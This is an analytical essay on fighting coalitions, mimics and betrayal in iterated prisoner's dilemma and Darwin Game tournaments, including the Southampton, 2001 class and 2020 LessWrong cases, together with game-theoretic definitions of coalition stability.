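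**Forming a faction.** Some members can agree on a further code and support a leader of their own. Suppose that the new leader has g helpers among the other 19 ordinary members. The whole faction defects against the old leader, the helpers let the new one exploit them, and the new leader cooperates with outsiders. The scores are

- new leader: 1 + 5g + 3(19 − g) + 240 = 298 + 2g
- old leader: 5(19 − g) + (g + 1) + 240 = 336 − 4g.

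With seven helpers, the new leader wins 312 to 308, so a faction of eight out of 20 is enough. But if the helpers keep fighting outsiders, they score only 135, two points less than they did as loyal members. Under the new leader, they have the same reasons as before to break the rules.

Members of the faction also have to identify one another. A program must send the additional signal before it knows whether its partner belongs to the faction, so loyal members see it as well. An unexpected defection would probably end their cooperation in a game without noise, but with noise it can look like a misfire. The old leader would meet the eight rebels one at a time, with no memory of earlier matches, so it could not distinguish a revolt from eight separate refusals.

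Slany and Kienreich entered a group of programs under the name of an invented student. The group also cooperated, though imperfectly, with their CosaNostra programs, and they report that the organisers apparently did not notice. Because both groups belonged to the same two people, this shows how to hide a subgroup from organisers, but not whether it could be hidden from fellow members.

### The price of loyalty in real fields

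In the example, a member loses many points by fighting outsiders, because they cooperate for as long as their opponent does. Many real opponents don't behave this way. The 18 test programs that Rogers and colleagues used include several that move at random or in a fixed pattern, and a program loses nothing by defecting against those. When the test programs played each other without noise, always defect averaged 2.175 points a turn and tit-for-tat averaged 2.647. A fighting member could therefore have gained about half a point a turn by switching to tit-for-tat, about a quarter of the 2-point gain in the example.

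With 10 per cent noise, even this gain disappeared. Always defect averaged 2.278 and tit-for-tat 2.245. To profit from not fighting, a member would have needed a better program, such as Gradual, which retaliates for longer after each successive defection and averaged 2.410. When Rogers and colleagues added a leader with four ordinary members, those members averaged about 2.29 and the best outsider only 2.218, so their authors had much less reason to be dissatisfied.

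Members did worse in the noisy league of 2005. Au and Nau (2006), in *Maintaining Cooperation in Noisy Environments*, point out that the Southampton coalition's average was below the score of every version of their own program. The coalition's 19 members other than the leader averaged about 377 points per match, 8 per cent less than the best version. In the example, a loyal member scores 47 per cent less than an outsider.

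A program could still gain by cooperating with outsiders, at least if it could keep cooperation going despite the noise. In Au's data, his program typically earned about 530 points from a match with a cooperative opponent and about 260 from a match with a coalition member. So in noisy play, a disloyal author's gain depends on how well her program can sustain cooperation with outsiders.

### Points or first place

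These gains matter only to an author who wants points for her own program. If only first place counts, a member with 137 points and one with 297 have both lost. The author can't win by leaving the coalition either, since her program would then score 262 and the leader 338. She gives up nothing she values by staying loyal, so friendship or a promised share of the prize may be reason enough to do so.

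Which rule a member is likely to break depends on what its author wants. An author who wants points will stop fighting and has little reason to interfere with the leader. An author who only wants to win gains nothing by stopping, but she may pose as the leader or organise a faction. Most authors probably want some of both. Slany and Kienreich are proud of the second places that their best program without a coalition achieved, and Au and Nau are proud of their third place. People like them would be tempted to move from last place to second even if they couldn't overtake the leader.

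The conflict disappears when a coalition has a single author. *Strong Reciprocity Rules OK* makes the parallel point that, in biology, if the ordinary members are relatives of the leader, their payoffs have to include what the leader gains, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. The 2004 results list the three winning Southampton leaders under Gopal Ramchurn's name, but the University of Southampton named five people as the team. They could share the credit whichever program won, and none had a program of their own to protect.

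Even for a single author, sacrificing the scores of 20 programs makes sense only if she cares about the best score and not the total. The 21 programs in the example earn 3,080 points together, most of which the ordinary members earn. They would earn 6,300 if they all cooperated with everyone.

### Whether the coalition won in 2004

Critics of Southampton's victory objected to this. When Bertram (2004) mentioned the result in *Iterated PD*, on the weblog Crooked Timber, John Quiggin replied in the comments that the claim to have won depended on a tournament-style payoff. The leaders took the top places, but the group's average was apparently low. In the example, the coalition includes the winner, but its programs average 147 points while the outsiders average 260.

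Another commenter asked what the ordinary members gained, since every program is supposed to maximise its own result. A third, writing as dsquared, answered that one could ask the same about religious martyrs and soldiers who die for an empire. He argued that life offers a fair number of examples of such strategies because it often has tournament-style payoffs. Patri Friedman rejected the comparison, arguing that martyrs and soldiers use up significant resources before they die, whereas Southampton's extra entries cost nothing and the team had merely exploited a design flaw.

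Friedman is right about Southampton, but his objection doesn't hold when each entry has a different author, because the author of each extra program then gives up the score it could have earned outside the coalition. In the example, that is 125 points per turn, summed over all opponents. dsquared's comparison fits this case better, but it shows only that people sometimes make such sacrifices, not why they should.

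Southampton won within the rules, which ranked individual programs and allowed several entries. Quiggin's objection is that the win, though good evidence about what a ranking rewards, is poor evidence that a group would prosper by playing this way.

### Rewards by rank

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Caspar Oesterheld argues that the most principled way to reward entrants would be to pay them in proportion to their points. This is impractical because it rewards people merely for entering, an entry fee might bring the tournament under gambling law, and organisers can't hand out prestige proportionally. Most tournaments therefore reward rank, so an entrant can gain when another program loses points. Suppose a program could sometimes take 100 points from its opponent, undetected and without losing any of its own. An entrant paid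 by points would have no reason to do this, but one rewarded by rank always would, and would even give up a small amount of her own score for the opportunity.

Oesterheld doubts that spite matters much in simple prisoner's dilemma tournaments, because they offer no way to hurt an opponent at little loss to oneself. The payoffs support this for a program acting alone, since each side loses 2 points when mutual defection replaces mutual cooperation. He adds that spite loses its value in a large field, where a random opponent is unlikely to be a relevant rival. With only two entrants, however, the contest is zero-sum, and a larger field can become so if only two entrants have a realistic chance of winning and can recognise each other. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* is consistent with Oesterheld's assessment, since the successful programs it describes are only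 slightly envious.

A fighting coalition avoids both limits. The ordinary members lose points by harming outsiders and the leader benefits, so an author who cares only about the leader's rank loses nothing. She also doesn't have to identify the relevant rivals, because her programs fight every outsider. In the example, they reduce each outsider's score from 300 to 260 without lowering the leader's.

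As a remedy, Oesterheld proposes dividing the entrants into two groups at random. Each program plays only against the other group, and the organisers rank it only within its own, so it gains nothing by harming an opponent. He acknowledges that each program then meets about half as many opponents, which makes the results less reliable, and that observers might combine the two rankings or rerun the published programs as an ordinary round robin. If their version conferred prestige, the incentive to harm opponents would return. Organisers could publish less about the scores to prevent this, but then nobody could tell a narrow win from a clear one.

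The division works for entrants who act alone, but it would not stop a coalition. Suppose the first group contains the leader, 10 ordinary members and 40 outsiders, and the second contains the other 10 members and the remaining 40 outsiders. The members in the second group still submit to the leader and fight its rivals. The leader scores 10 × 5 + 40 × 3 = 170, and an outsider in its group scores 10 × 1 + 40 × 3 = 130. The leader outscores these outsiders by 31 per cent, the same as in the undivided tournament.

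If authors were paid by points, even a single author would have no reason to sacrifice any of her programs, since she would earn more than twice as much if they all cooperated with everyone. But she would have a reason to enter as many programs as the organisers allowed.

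## Two tournaments in which a coalition was betrayed from within

In the examples so far, a member of a fighting coalition gained most by cooperating with outsiders instead of fighting them. Authors betrayed their coalitions this way in two tournaments, a university class game in 2001 and a contest on the web forum LessWrong in 2020. Each member of these coalitions had a different author, so the authors had a conflict of interest, which the Southampton team never had.

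### The rules of the Darwin Game

Both tournaments used the Darwin Game. Each turn, both programs name a number from 0 to 5. If the numbers add up to 5 or less, each program earns its own number in points; otherwise, neither earns anything. Matches lasted about a hundred turns, but entrants did not know the exact length.

The format is a population tournament with the usual rule for reallocating copies. Each entrant starts with 100 copies, and the organiser pairs the copies at random, so a program often plays against itself.

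Competitive programs mostly play only 2 and 3. The table shows the row player's points.

| | The other plays 2 | The other plays 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Play 2** | 2 | 2 |
| **Play 3** | 3 | 0 |

This game is related to the prisoner's dilemma but is not a version of it. A reader pointed this out in a comment on *The Darwin Game* (2020), the announcement of the LessWrong contest, and identified the game as the Nash bargaining game, in which two players divide a fixed sum and get nothing if their demands add up to more than that sum. The organiser, who goes by lsusr, replied that the prisoner's dilemma was the name everyone had heard of.

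If 2 counts as cooperation and 3 as defection, then T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = 2, and neither condition for a prisoner's dilemma holds. First, P is lower than S, so the best reply to an opponent that always plays 3 is to play 2, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the best reply to constant defection is to defect. Second, T + S is more than 2R, so two programs earn most by taking turns at playing 3, which gives each an average of 2.5 points per turn. They first have to settle which of them starts, and they earn less in every turn in which both play the same number.

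The size a fighting coalition needs depends on how outsiders respond to it, because they can limit their losses by playing 2. Suppose members earn 2.5 points a turn from each other and always play 3 against outsiders, who also earn 2.5 from each other.

| Outsiders' response to constant 3s | Member earns | Outsider earns | Share of the population at which members outscore outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
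| Always play 3 | 0 | 0 | More than 50% |
| Alternate between 2 and 3 | 1.5 | 1 | More than 40% |
| Always play 2 | 3 | 2 | Any |

In the prisoner's dilemma, an equal fighting coalition needs more than half of the population only if outsiders refuse to give way.

The share of outsiders that submit can also grow over time, because they outscore those that refuse. As it grows, the coalition earns more by attacking. If a population starts with 28 per cent members, 31 per cent outsiders that submit and 41 per cent that refuse, the coalition shrinks to about 7 per cent in 15 generations. By then the outsiders that refuse have dropped to a sixth of the population. Below that level, members outscore even the outsiders that submit, so the coalition recovers and takes over.

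### How a mimic profits from the fight

Now suppose that all outsiders refuse to give way and that some programs pass as members but cooperate with everyone. Such a mimic earns 2.5 points a turn in every match. If L is the loyal members' share of the population and O the outsiders' share, the average scores are

- loyal member: 2.5 × (1 − O)
- outsider: 2.5 × (1 − L)
- mimic: 2.5.

Each of the two fighting groups loses points in proportion to the other's size, while the mimics lose none. The next table shows how a population changes when it starts with 40 per cent loyal members and 10 per cent mimics.

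| Generation | Loyal members | Mimics | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 16.7% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| 6 | 5.6% | 44.4% | 50.0% |

Loyal members outscore outsiders only if L is greater than O, and mimics count toward neither. If the mimics had been loyal, the coalition would have made up half of the population and kept its share. Instead, the mimics replace the loyal members within a few generations without ever exploiting them. They stop spreading once the loyal members have died out, because all the remaining programs then cooperate and earn the same score.

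The argument also works in the prisoner's dilemma, where the three scores are 3 − 2O, 3 − 2L and 3, so the mimic's advantage over loyal members doesn't depend on the unusual rules of the Darwin Game. Two other results do depend on those rules, because a small coalition can win by attacking only if outsiders have a reason to submit, and small differences in how fast programs start taking turns can decide the end of the game only if taking turns is the best way to cooperate.

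### The class game of 2001

Zvi Mowshowitz took part in the 2001 game and published an account of it in 2017. The numbers are his best recollection, and he never saw the other finalists' code. The game was the last in a course called Rational Choice. About 30 students each described a program to the professor, who coded it, and the tournament ran for 200 generations. The result counted towards the Golden Shark, the prize for the best performance in the whole course. A student called David was leading, and Mowshowitz was second.

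David used the class mailing list to recruit a large group. Its members agreed to enter programs that would open with 2, 0, 2, cooperate with any opponent that did the same, and play 3 against everyone else. This was an equal fighting coalition with a three-move recognition code. When two members met, they each earned 4 points while exchanging the code, instead of the 7.5 they could have earned by taking turns.

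David and two others instead entered programs that opened with the code but also cooperated with outsiders. Each program started with 100 copies. After one generation, the loyal members had about 98 copies each and the three mimics had about 130 each. Mowshowitz's program, which was outside the coalition, had about 109. A program that always played 3, even against its own copies, did worst.

The loyal members then declined, slowly at first and later faster. The outsiders that had not given way to them also died out. Mowshowitz had chosen a middle course, with a program that kept alternating between 2 and 3 even when the opponent played only 3. This earned his program 1 point a turn and gave the attacker 1.5, less than the attacker could have earned by cooperating.

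Soon only the three mimics and Mowshowitz's program were left. They all cooperated, so the result depended on how efficiently they did so. Mowshowitz expected to win, because the mimics still spent three turns of every match on a now useless code. But for reasons he never discovered, his program was slowly losing ground when the game ended. One of the other two mimics won and David's came fourth. Mowshowitz had done well enough to take the Golden Shark. He thinks David may have lost the prize because of his breach, since an intact coalition would have eliminated Mowshowitz's program early.

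In his view, about two more loyal members would have reversed the outcome. The coalition would then have grown from the start and wiped out every program that did not send the code. He is judging from memory, and nobody reran the game, but a rough calculation supports him. With 30 entries, replacing one outsider with a loyal member gives each loyal copy a partner in one more of its 30 matches. If a loyal copy earns 1.5 points a turn more from a partner than from an outsider, its average rises by 0.05 points, or about 2 per cent, which is as much as the loyal members fell short by in the first generation. But the extra members would have protected the coalition only from outsiders. Mowshowitz expects that the mimics would still have finished with more copies than the loyal members.

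He also thinks that changing the second move of the code, a 0, might have been enough. An outsider could score up to 5 points against a member playing 0. If the members had played 5 instead, they would still have earned nothing from each other on that turn, but outsiders would have earned nothing either.

At the class party after the game, the other students mostly wanted to talk about how badly David had behaved. Mowshowitz found this hard to understand, because he thought anyone who cared about winning would obviously send the code and then cooperate with outsiders. When he described the set-up online and asked readers to predict the result, one of them called this the obvious choice. The coalition's members had relied entirely on each other's word. Their programs could test an opponent only by its first three moves, and a mimic's were the same as everyone else's.

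### The shared program of 2020

lsusr's version of the game changed several rules that matter to coalitions. Each program could read its opponent's code, and each received the number of the current generation. A program that met its own copy automatically got 2.5 points a turn, so entrants with many copies had an advantage. lsusr encouraged players to make agreements, but only if their LessWrong accounts were older than the announcement, to keep anyone from entering several programs under different names. In all, 54 programs took part. Players had entered 33 of them, and the other 21 were deliberately simple programs by lsusr.

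A player called Vanilla_cabs had read about the 2001 game and concluded that its coalition had no way to enforce its agreement. Vanilla_cabs proposed that all members enter the same program, CloneBot, which would compare its opponent's code with its own before cooperating as a fellow member. Vanilla_cabs promised that there was "No way to cheat that!"

If all members entered the same program, they would all tie, so the agreement was to expire at generation 90. Until then, the shared code controlled everything the clones did. Afterward, each clone would follow a section that its own author had written and that the check ignored. When two clones met, they also compared these sections to determine which of them would play 3 first, and the advantage changed sides between generations. The clones could therefore start taking turns at once, without using any moves for a recognition code.

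Anyone could sign up to join. If at least six people did, Vanilla_cabs would publish their names, and everyone on the list would have to enter a clone. The list had ten names. Eight of these players kept their promise, one entered nothing, and a player called Multicore entered a mimic.

The coalition's eight programs made up only 15 per cent of the 54 entrants, far too few to fight everyone from the beginning. So in the first ten generations, a clone often backed down if an outsider also played 3. Between generations 10 and 60, the clones were to become steadily more aggressive. Vanilla_cabs had to fix this schedule in advance because a program had no information about how large the coalition had become.

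Another player, Measure, objected in the comments on *The Darwin Game* that if everyone complied with the plan, the clones would eliminate the other programs and then face the same contest among themselves. Everyone would therefore prefer that the coalition didn't exist, but once it did, each player would be better off inside it. Measure also asked how surprised people would be if someone got around the check.

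Several members were trying to cheat the coalition. Vanilla_cabs had left an obvious flaw in the early code to find out who could be trusted, and showed that code to about three of them. Only Lanrian reported the flaw, later citing a wish to belong to a coalition that worked. Taleuntum and philh both spotted a flaw and said nothing, because they planned to use it. Taleuntum gave up the idea when Vanilla_cabs repaired the code, but philh looked for a way around the repair and asked for an exception to the check on a pretext, hoping it would open a new hole. Both entered proper clones in the end, but only because they had found no way to cheat.

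Before the tournament, philh estimated a 60 per cent chance that some member would enter something other than a clone, but only a 5 per cent chance that such a program would pass the check.

### Multicore's mimic

Multicore originally planned to copy the clones' code once it was public and build a mimic from it. When Vanilla_cabs decided to keep the code secret, Multicore asked to join the coalition instead. Vanilla_cabs accepted because the coalition was close to its minimum of six and some people might still have dropped out.

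The check split both programs into lines and compared everything before each author's own section. That section could contain anything, as long as every line began with at least eight spaces. Multicore spent more than eight hours looking for a gap and even read the source code of Python, the contest's programming language. The gap was in how the check handled an obscure character called the group separator. The function that split the code into lines treats this character as the end of a line, but Python itself does not.

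Multicore replaced the line breaks in the second half of the shared code with this character, starting inside a comment, which is text that Python ignores. The check still matched these lines to those in any other clone, but Python treated them as one long comment and went straight to Multicore's own section, which was supposed to remain inactive until generation 90.

According to Multicore's write-up in the comments on *The Darwin Game*, the mimic did not exploit the loyal clones. It cooperated with them through the clones' own function until generation 90, and after that it would have treated them like any other opponent. It broke only the rule about outsiders, because it kept cooperating with outsiders while the clones became more aggressive.

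Multicore considered a way to exploit the clones. After the first turn, a clone repeated its partner's last move. In a 100-turn match, an opponent that alternated between 0 and 5 would have earned the usual 250 points, and the clone would have earned two or three fewer. But with an odd number of turns, the clone would have finished two or three points ahead. Multicore knew only that there would be at least 100 turns, and decided against the gamble.

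The mimic had other advantages. In early generations it eventually submitted to opponents that kept playing 3, and later it stopped letting others outscore it. It could also simulate very simple opponents to find the best sequence of moves against them. Multicore belonged to one coalition and led another, having persuaded two people who had no time to write a serious entry to submit simple programs for the mimic to simulate. Once an opponent had opened with two 2s, these programs would play 2 for the rest of the match, so the mimic could play 3 against them from then on.

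### Three runs with different winners

lsusr published results from three runs of the 2020 game. Only the last one counts, because mistakes in the set-up spoiled the other two.

| | First run | Second run | Official run |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fault** | Programs received their own last move as if it were the opponent's, and the generation number stayed at 0 | One entrant was missing | None reported |
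| **Loyal clones** | One won, in generation 247 | Extinct by generation 60 | Extinct by generation 49 |
| **Mimic** | Extinct in generation 243 | Listed first of four survivors in generation 500 | Won, with the last rival extinct in generation 1,208 |

In the first run, the clones made up more than half of the population by generation 10, and according to *The Mutant Game* (2020), the last outsider died out in generation 46. After that, the clones could only displace each other, which they did because of the faults. When two clones met, one got 300 points and the other 200, instead of 250 each. *The Mutant Game* explains that the generation number was supposed to determine which clone had the advantage. Since this number stayed at 0, the same clone of each pair got the 300 points every time. Two clones died out before generation 90, and Taleuntum's clone eventually won.

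While preparing a report on this run, lsusr read the clones' code and found a secret faction of two programs. Each recognized the other by searching its opponent's code for a line from the film *The Matrix*. After the treaty expired in generation 90, they would keep cooperating with each other. In generation 150, one would play 5 and the other 0 in every match between them, so the first would get all the points. The faction thus had a leader, unlike the coalition, whose members were equals. Vanilla_cabs knew about the faction and kept it secret at lsusr's request.

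The faction broke no rule, because the agreement let members do what they liked after generation 90. Its code never took effect, because in the first run the programs never received a generation number above 0, and in the other two both members of the faction died out before generation 60. The showdown that the clones' programmers had planned for generation 90 did not happen in any of the three runs.

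In the second run, the clones did become more aggressive on schedule, and all of them died out between generations 42 and 60. A comment on *The Darwin Game* explains that the mimic profited because the clones attacked everyone else but left it alone, and it cooperated with both sides while they weakened each other. From about generation 100, all the remaining programs cooperated with each other and their numbers changed mostly by chance. The mimic survived to generation 500 along with three outsiders, one of them Mowshowitz's.

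In the official run, Measure's program led for the first 20 generations, and the mimic overtook it in the next 20. The clones died out between generations 43 and 49. The mimic then outlasted every other program, as lsusr reports in the last instalment of *The Darwin Game* (2020).

### What the differences between the runs show

The mimic came out ahead in both runs in which the clones became more aggressive. In the first run, where they did not, it led only narrowly in generation 30, with 1,013 copies to the best clone's 950, and later lost the lead. lsusr was puzzled at the time that the only traitor among the clones was not far ahead. A mimic of this kind gains only if loyal members fight outsiders and it does not. Because the generation number was stuck at 0, the clones never reached their most aggressive phase.

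The first run is an imperfect test of this explanation because its faults changed much more than the clones' aggression. An outsider that received its own last move instead of its opponent's could hardly take turns with anyone. The clones could still split 5 points every turn with each other, so they would probably have overrun such outsiders regardless of how aggressively they played against them.

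The other two runs had almost the same programs, but some of the results were very different. The second run lacked one entrant, which predicted its opponents' moves by running their code. Measure's program exploited this with hidden instructions that made the entrant play 0 for the whole match. Measure's program survived the whole second run but died out in generation 436 of the official run, even though the entrant it could exploit was present. A simple program by the player Insub died out in generation 254 of the second run but came second in the official one. The additional entrant may have caused these reversals, or they may have been due to luck in the random pairings.

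The mimic succeeded in both runs, which is some evidence that its success was not an accident, but the two runs used nearly the same programs. Only many repetitions can show how often a winner would win again, as they did for tit-for-tat in Axelrod's second tournament. Mowshowitz asked in the comments on *The Darwin Game* whether repeated runs would look alike, and whether a match length of 101 turns would change the result. The choice of 100 turns favoured some entrants, because two programs that take turns playing 3 come out exactly even only if the number of turns is even.

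The result also doesn't show how much of the mimic's success came from passing as a clone. The two helpers can't have contributed much, since they died out in generations 6 and 7. The simulator contributed even less by itself, since it had worked only on those helpers, as Multicore later found. But the mimic was also carefully written and changed its play over time. Insub's program, which had no help from the clones, repeated the opponent's last move whenever the two previous numbers had added up to 5, and otherwise chose at random between two numbers. It outlasted every clone by more than a thousand generations, so a program may have gained almost as much by staying out of the conflict as by belonging to the coalition.

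The two tournaments are also not independent, because the players of 2020 had read Mowshowitz's account and designed both the coalition and the mimic with it in mind. Still, the later game shows that a similar breach could succeed even against authors who expected it and had written a check to prevent it. Running the official game many times, with a ninth loyal clone in place of the mimic in half of the runs, would measure more fairly what the breach was worth. lsusr published the code needed to do this, and Multicore wondered in the comments who would have won without the mimic.

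## What it means for a coalition to be stable

In both tournaments, the loyal members kept to an agreement that helped a mimic win. Whether members have a reason to keep such an agreement depends on what else they could do, and definitions of stability differ mainly in which alternatives they include. The table applies the main definitions to an equal fighting coalition of 60 out of 100 programs, whose authors want as many points as possible. The 40 outsiders cooperate with any program that cooperates with them.

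| Kind of stability | Condition | Does the coalition of 60 meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | No author can gain by changing her own program | No |
| Strong equilibrium | No group of authors can all gain by changing their programs together | No |
| Coalition-proof equilibrium | No group can all gain through a plan that its own members would keep | No |
| Internal stability | No member would gain by leaving | Yes |
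| External stability | No outsider would gain by joining | No |
| Evolutionary stability | Once nearly all programs follow the rules, a few different programs cannot spread | Only in a weak sense |

### How much patience cooperation needs

Of the coalition's two rules, cooperating with fellow members is easier to sustain than fighting outsiders. Suppose two members play grim trigger against each other. After every turn, the match continues with probability p. From the current turn on, a member that always cooperates can expect

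R + pR + p²R + … = R/(1 − p).

If it defects now, it gets T once and P in every later turn:

T + pP/(1 − p).

Cooperating is at least as good if

p ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

At p = 1/2, each turn is followed by one more on average. Matches with an average length of 200 turns have p = 0.995, so tournament matches are long enough by a wide margin. (The same formula works for players who are certain to continue but value later points less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the two readings of p make little mathematical difference.)

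A milder punishment deters defection only if members are more patient. A member that defects once against tit-for-tat and then returns to cooperation gets 5 and 0 in two turns instead of 3 and 3. It gains 2 points now and loses 3 a turn later, so tit-for-tat deters the defection only if 3p ≥ 2, or p ≥ 2/3.

Patience makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, whatever the value of p. The folk theorem, a result in game theory, implies that sufficiently patient players have equilibria with any proportion of mutual cooperation, from none to all.

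### Why patience can't sustain permanent exploitation

In a led coalition, an ordinary member that submits to the leader gets 0 points in every turn of their match. If it always defected, it would get at least 1 point per turn, whatever the leader did. A higher p adds more turns, and in each of them the member scores less by submitting than by defecting.

Exploitation can last if the exploited program gets something back within the match. Suppose two programs take turns exploiting each other. The one whose turn it is to submit expects 0 now, 5 in the next turn, 0 in the one after that, and so on. This is at least as good as mutual defection if

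5p/(1 − p²) ≥ 1/(1 − p),

or p ≥ 1/4. Taking turns therefore requires less patience than constant cooperation, although it earns each program only about 2.5 points a turn. A permanent leader could also keep a very patient member by cooperating with it in slightly more than a third of the turns. The member would then average just over 1 point a turn and the leader about 4.3.

The reward could also come from other matches. In the earlier example with 20 ordinary members, each member gets 3 points a turn from each of its 19 fellow members, 2 more than if both defected. A member that refuses the leader gains between 1 and 3 points a turn, but it would lose 4 if just two fellow members stopped cooperating with it in response. That threat would be strong enough, but the fellow members can't carry it out because they have no record of the match with the leader.

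A memory of earlier matches would not be enough. In *The Art of War*, Lee, Harper and Fryer (2014) simulated programs that can keep a record of each opponent because every program has a permanent identification number. But these programs share no information, so none could learn how an opponent had treated a third program. Members would need a common record of all matches. They would also need a reason to act on it, because a member that stops cooperating with a fellow member itself loses 2 points a turn.

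### When members know the last turn

If members know when a match ends, backward induction threatens cooperation among equals too. An author can always gain 2 points per match by making her program defect one turn earlier than the others, and this can repeat until every program defects from the start.

Constant defection is then the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. This stricter version of Nash equilibrium requires each player's strategy to remain a best reply after any sequence of earlier moves, which rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out. The requirement matters less for submitted programs, because a program carries out its punishments whether or not they raise its score, but even a program cannot punish a defection on the last turn.

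The argument works even if members don't know exactly when the match ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is enough that they can calculate a turn after which the chance of further play stays too low to outweigh an immediate gain. The encyclopedia also expresses doubt that real players could make this calculation, or would trust each other to have made it.

A coalition may survive a known last turn if its authors ignore small gains. Defecting on the last turn of a 200-turn match gains 2 points, a third of one per cent of the 600 that full cooperation earns. Game theorists call cooperating in all but the last few turns an epsilon equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain more than some small amount by changing strategy alone. In a population tournament, however, small margins compound. If new variants keep appearing, each one that defects a turn earlier can displace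 the one before it.

### Leaving is not the same as mimicry

Uncertainty about the last turn protects cooperation inside the coalition, but it gives members no reason to fight outsiders. Let the coalition have m members in a population of n programs, and let every program play one turn against each of the others. As before, the calculation leaves out the recognition code. A loyal member earns 3 points from each of m − 1 fellow members and 1 from each of n − m outsiders. If it leaves, the remaining members fight it and the outsiders cooperate with it. As a mimic, it gets cooperation from both sides. The scores are

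- loyal member: 3(m − 1) + (n − m) = 2m + n − 3
- former member: (m − 1) + 3(n − m) = 3n − 2m − 1
- mimic: 3(n − 1).

Leaving does not pay if 2m + n − 3 ≥ 3n − 2m − 1, or

m ≥ (n + 1)/2.

A mimic earns 2 points more than a loyal member for each of the n − m outsiders, so it outscores loyal members at any coalition size, as long as there are outsiders.

| Members among 100 programs | Loyal member | After leaving | As a mimic |
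|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 137 | 259 | 297 |
| 50 | 197 | 199 | 297 |
| 51 | 199 | 197 | 297 |
| 60 | 217 | 179 | 297 |
| 99 | 295 | 101 | 297 |

Leaving a coalition and mimicking a member differ in how the other members respond. They start defecting against a program that leaves, which loses it more points the larger the coalition is. They don't respond to a mimic, because they never observe its matches with outsiders. A coalition can therefore prevent departures by growing, but growth only makes mimicry less profitable.

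The gain is smaller if many outsiders defect regardless, or if they play grim trigger and the recognition code contains a defection.

Economists who study cartels call a group internally stable if no member would gain by leaving and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues introduced these conditions in 1983. The coalition of 60 is internally stable, since a member would earn 179 instead of 217 by leaving. It isn't externally stable, because an outsider earns 177 and would earn 219 by joining. Admitting the outsider would also earn each existing member 2 more points, since it would have one fewer program to fight.

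In general, outsiders gain by joining if m is greater than (n − 1)/2. A coalition with open membership therefore tends to grow until it includes everyone if it starts with more than half of the population, and to dissolve if it starts with less. Outsiders lose points to a fighting coalition, whereas a firm can profit by staying out of a cartel. The cartel's members restrict their output to raise the price, and the outside firm can sell at that price without restricting its own output.

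A coalition is internally stable if no member can gain by leaving openly, but it is a Nash equilibrium only if no author can gain by making any change to her program. The coalition of 60 is not a Nash equilibrium because a member can raise its score from 217 to 297 by becoming a mimic. An equal coalition that doesn't fight would be one if p is at least 1/2 and everyone else also cooperates conditionally. But without noise, its members would score no more than the outsiders.

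### When several members leave together

An author who wouldn't leave a coalition on their own might leave it with others. *Acceptable points in general cooperative n-person games* (Aumann, 1959) introduced the strong equilibrium, in which no group of players of any size can change strategies together so that every member gains. *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (Aumann, 1960) summarises the earlier paper's main theorem, which relates "acceptable" payoffs in a single play of a game to average payoffs in the strong equilibria of its repeated version.

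To separate this problem from mimicry, suppose that a perfect membership test keeps mimics out. If g members leave together, each of them earns 3n − 3 − 2(m − g) points, which is more than a loyal member earned if

g > 2m − n.

Members of the coalition of 60 gain by leaving only if at least 21 of them leave together. Each member who leaves then earns 219 points instead of 217. If all 60 left, everyone would earn 297. Measure likewise said that everyone would be better off without the 2020 coalition.

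This applies to authors who want points. In a population tournament, only relative scores count, so the 60 members would not gain by disbanding. Their share of the population grows as long as they fight, and would stay the same if they all stopped.

Moreno and Wooders (1996) explain that strong equilibrium is too strict a test because it rejects an agreement even if the plan to break it would itself be broken. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, considered players who can discuss their strategies freely but can't make binding commitments, as is the case for most program authors before a tournament. An agreement is coalition-proof if no group can improve on it through a self-enforcing plan. A plan is self-enforcing if no smaller group within the breakaway group would gain by departing from it through another self-enforcing plan.

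Strong and coalition-proof equilibria can differ when the players know which turn is last. If two members both defect in that turn, each gets 1 point, but they could get 3 each by agreeing to cooperate, so mutual defection is not a strong equilibrium. It is still coalition-proof, because each member would gain by breaking that agreement. The companion paper *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria II* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1987) applies the concept to cooperation in games of limited length, among other problems.

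A faction in a led coalition can fail for the same reason. In the earlier example, the faction's helpers would each score 295 if they let a new leader exploit them but stopped fighting outsiders. A loyal member scores only 137, so they would all welcome this plan. But a helper could score 296 by refusing the new leader, so the plan is not self-enforcing.

Coalition-proofness makes no difference for the coalition of 60, because a group of 21 that left would have no reason to return. A program that went back alone would earn 177 points instead of 219, and if all 21 went back together, each would earn 217.

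Conditional cooperation among all programs, by contrast, is a strong equilibrium if p is at least 1/2 and every program punishes a defection permanently. A breakaway group can't gain at the expense of the others, because no program can expect more than 3 points a turn against such opponents. Within the group, two programs can earn at most 6 points a turn between them, so the members can't all earn more than they did before.

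### Evolutionary stability

In a population tournament, programs multiply or disappear without their authors choosing anything. To apply the idea of stability here, let V(i, j) be the score of program i against program j. According to a condition by the biologist John Maynard Smith, program i will drive out any sufficiently small group of invaders that all play j if

V(i, i) > V(j, i), or V(i, i) = V(j, i) and V(i, j) > V(j, j).

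Suppose every program in the population belongs to an equal fighting coalition. An invader that doesn't know the code earns 1 point a turn from members, who earn 3 from each other, so it dies out. A mimic that cooperates with everyone earns 3 points from members and from its own copies, and members earn 3 from it. Because all four scores are equal, the condition fails and the mimics remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that no strategy in a repeated game can satisfy the condition, because each has rivals that play exactly as it does when they meet it or each other.

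Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak proposed a weaker condition, which replaces the last ">" with "≥". It guarantees only that a small enough group of invaders won't drive the original program to extinction. The coalition meets this condition if its members keep punishing defections after the code. Otherwise, a program that sent the code and then defected could spread.

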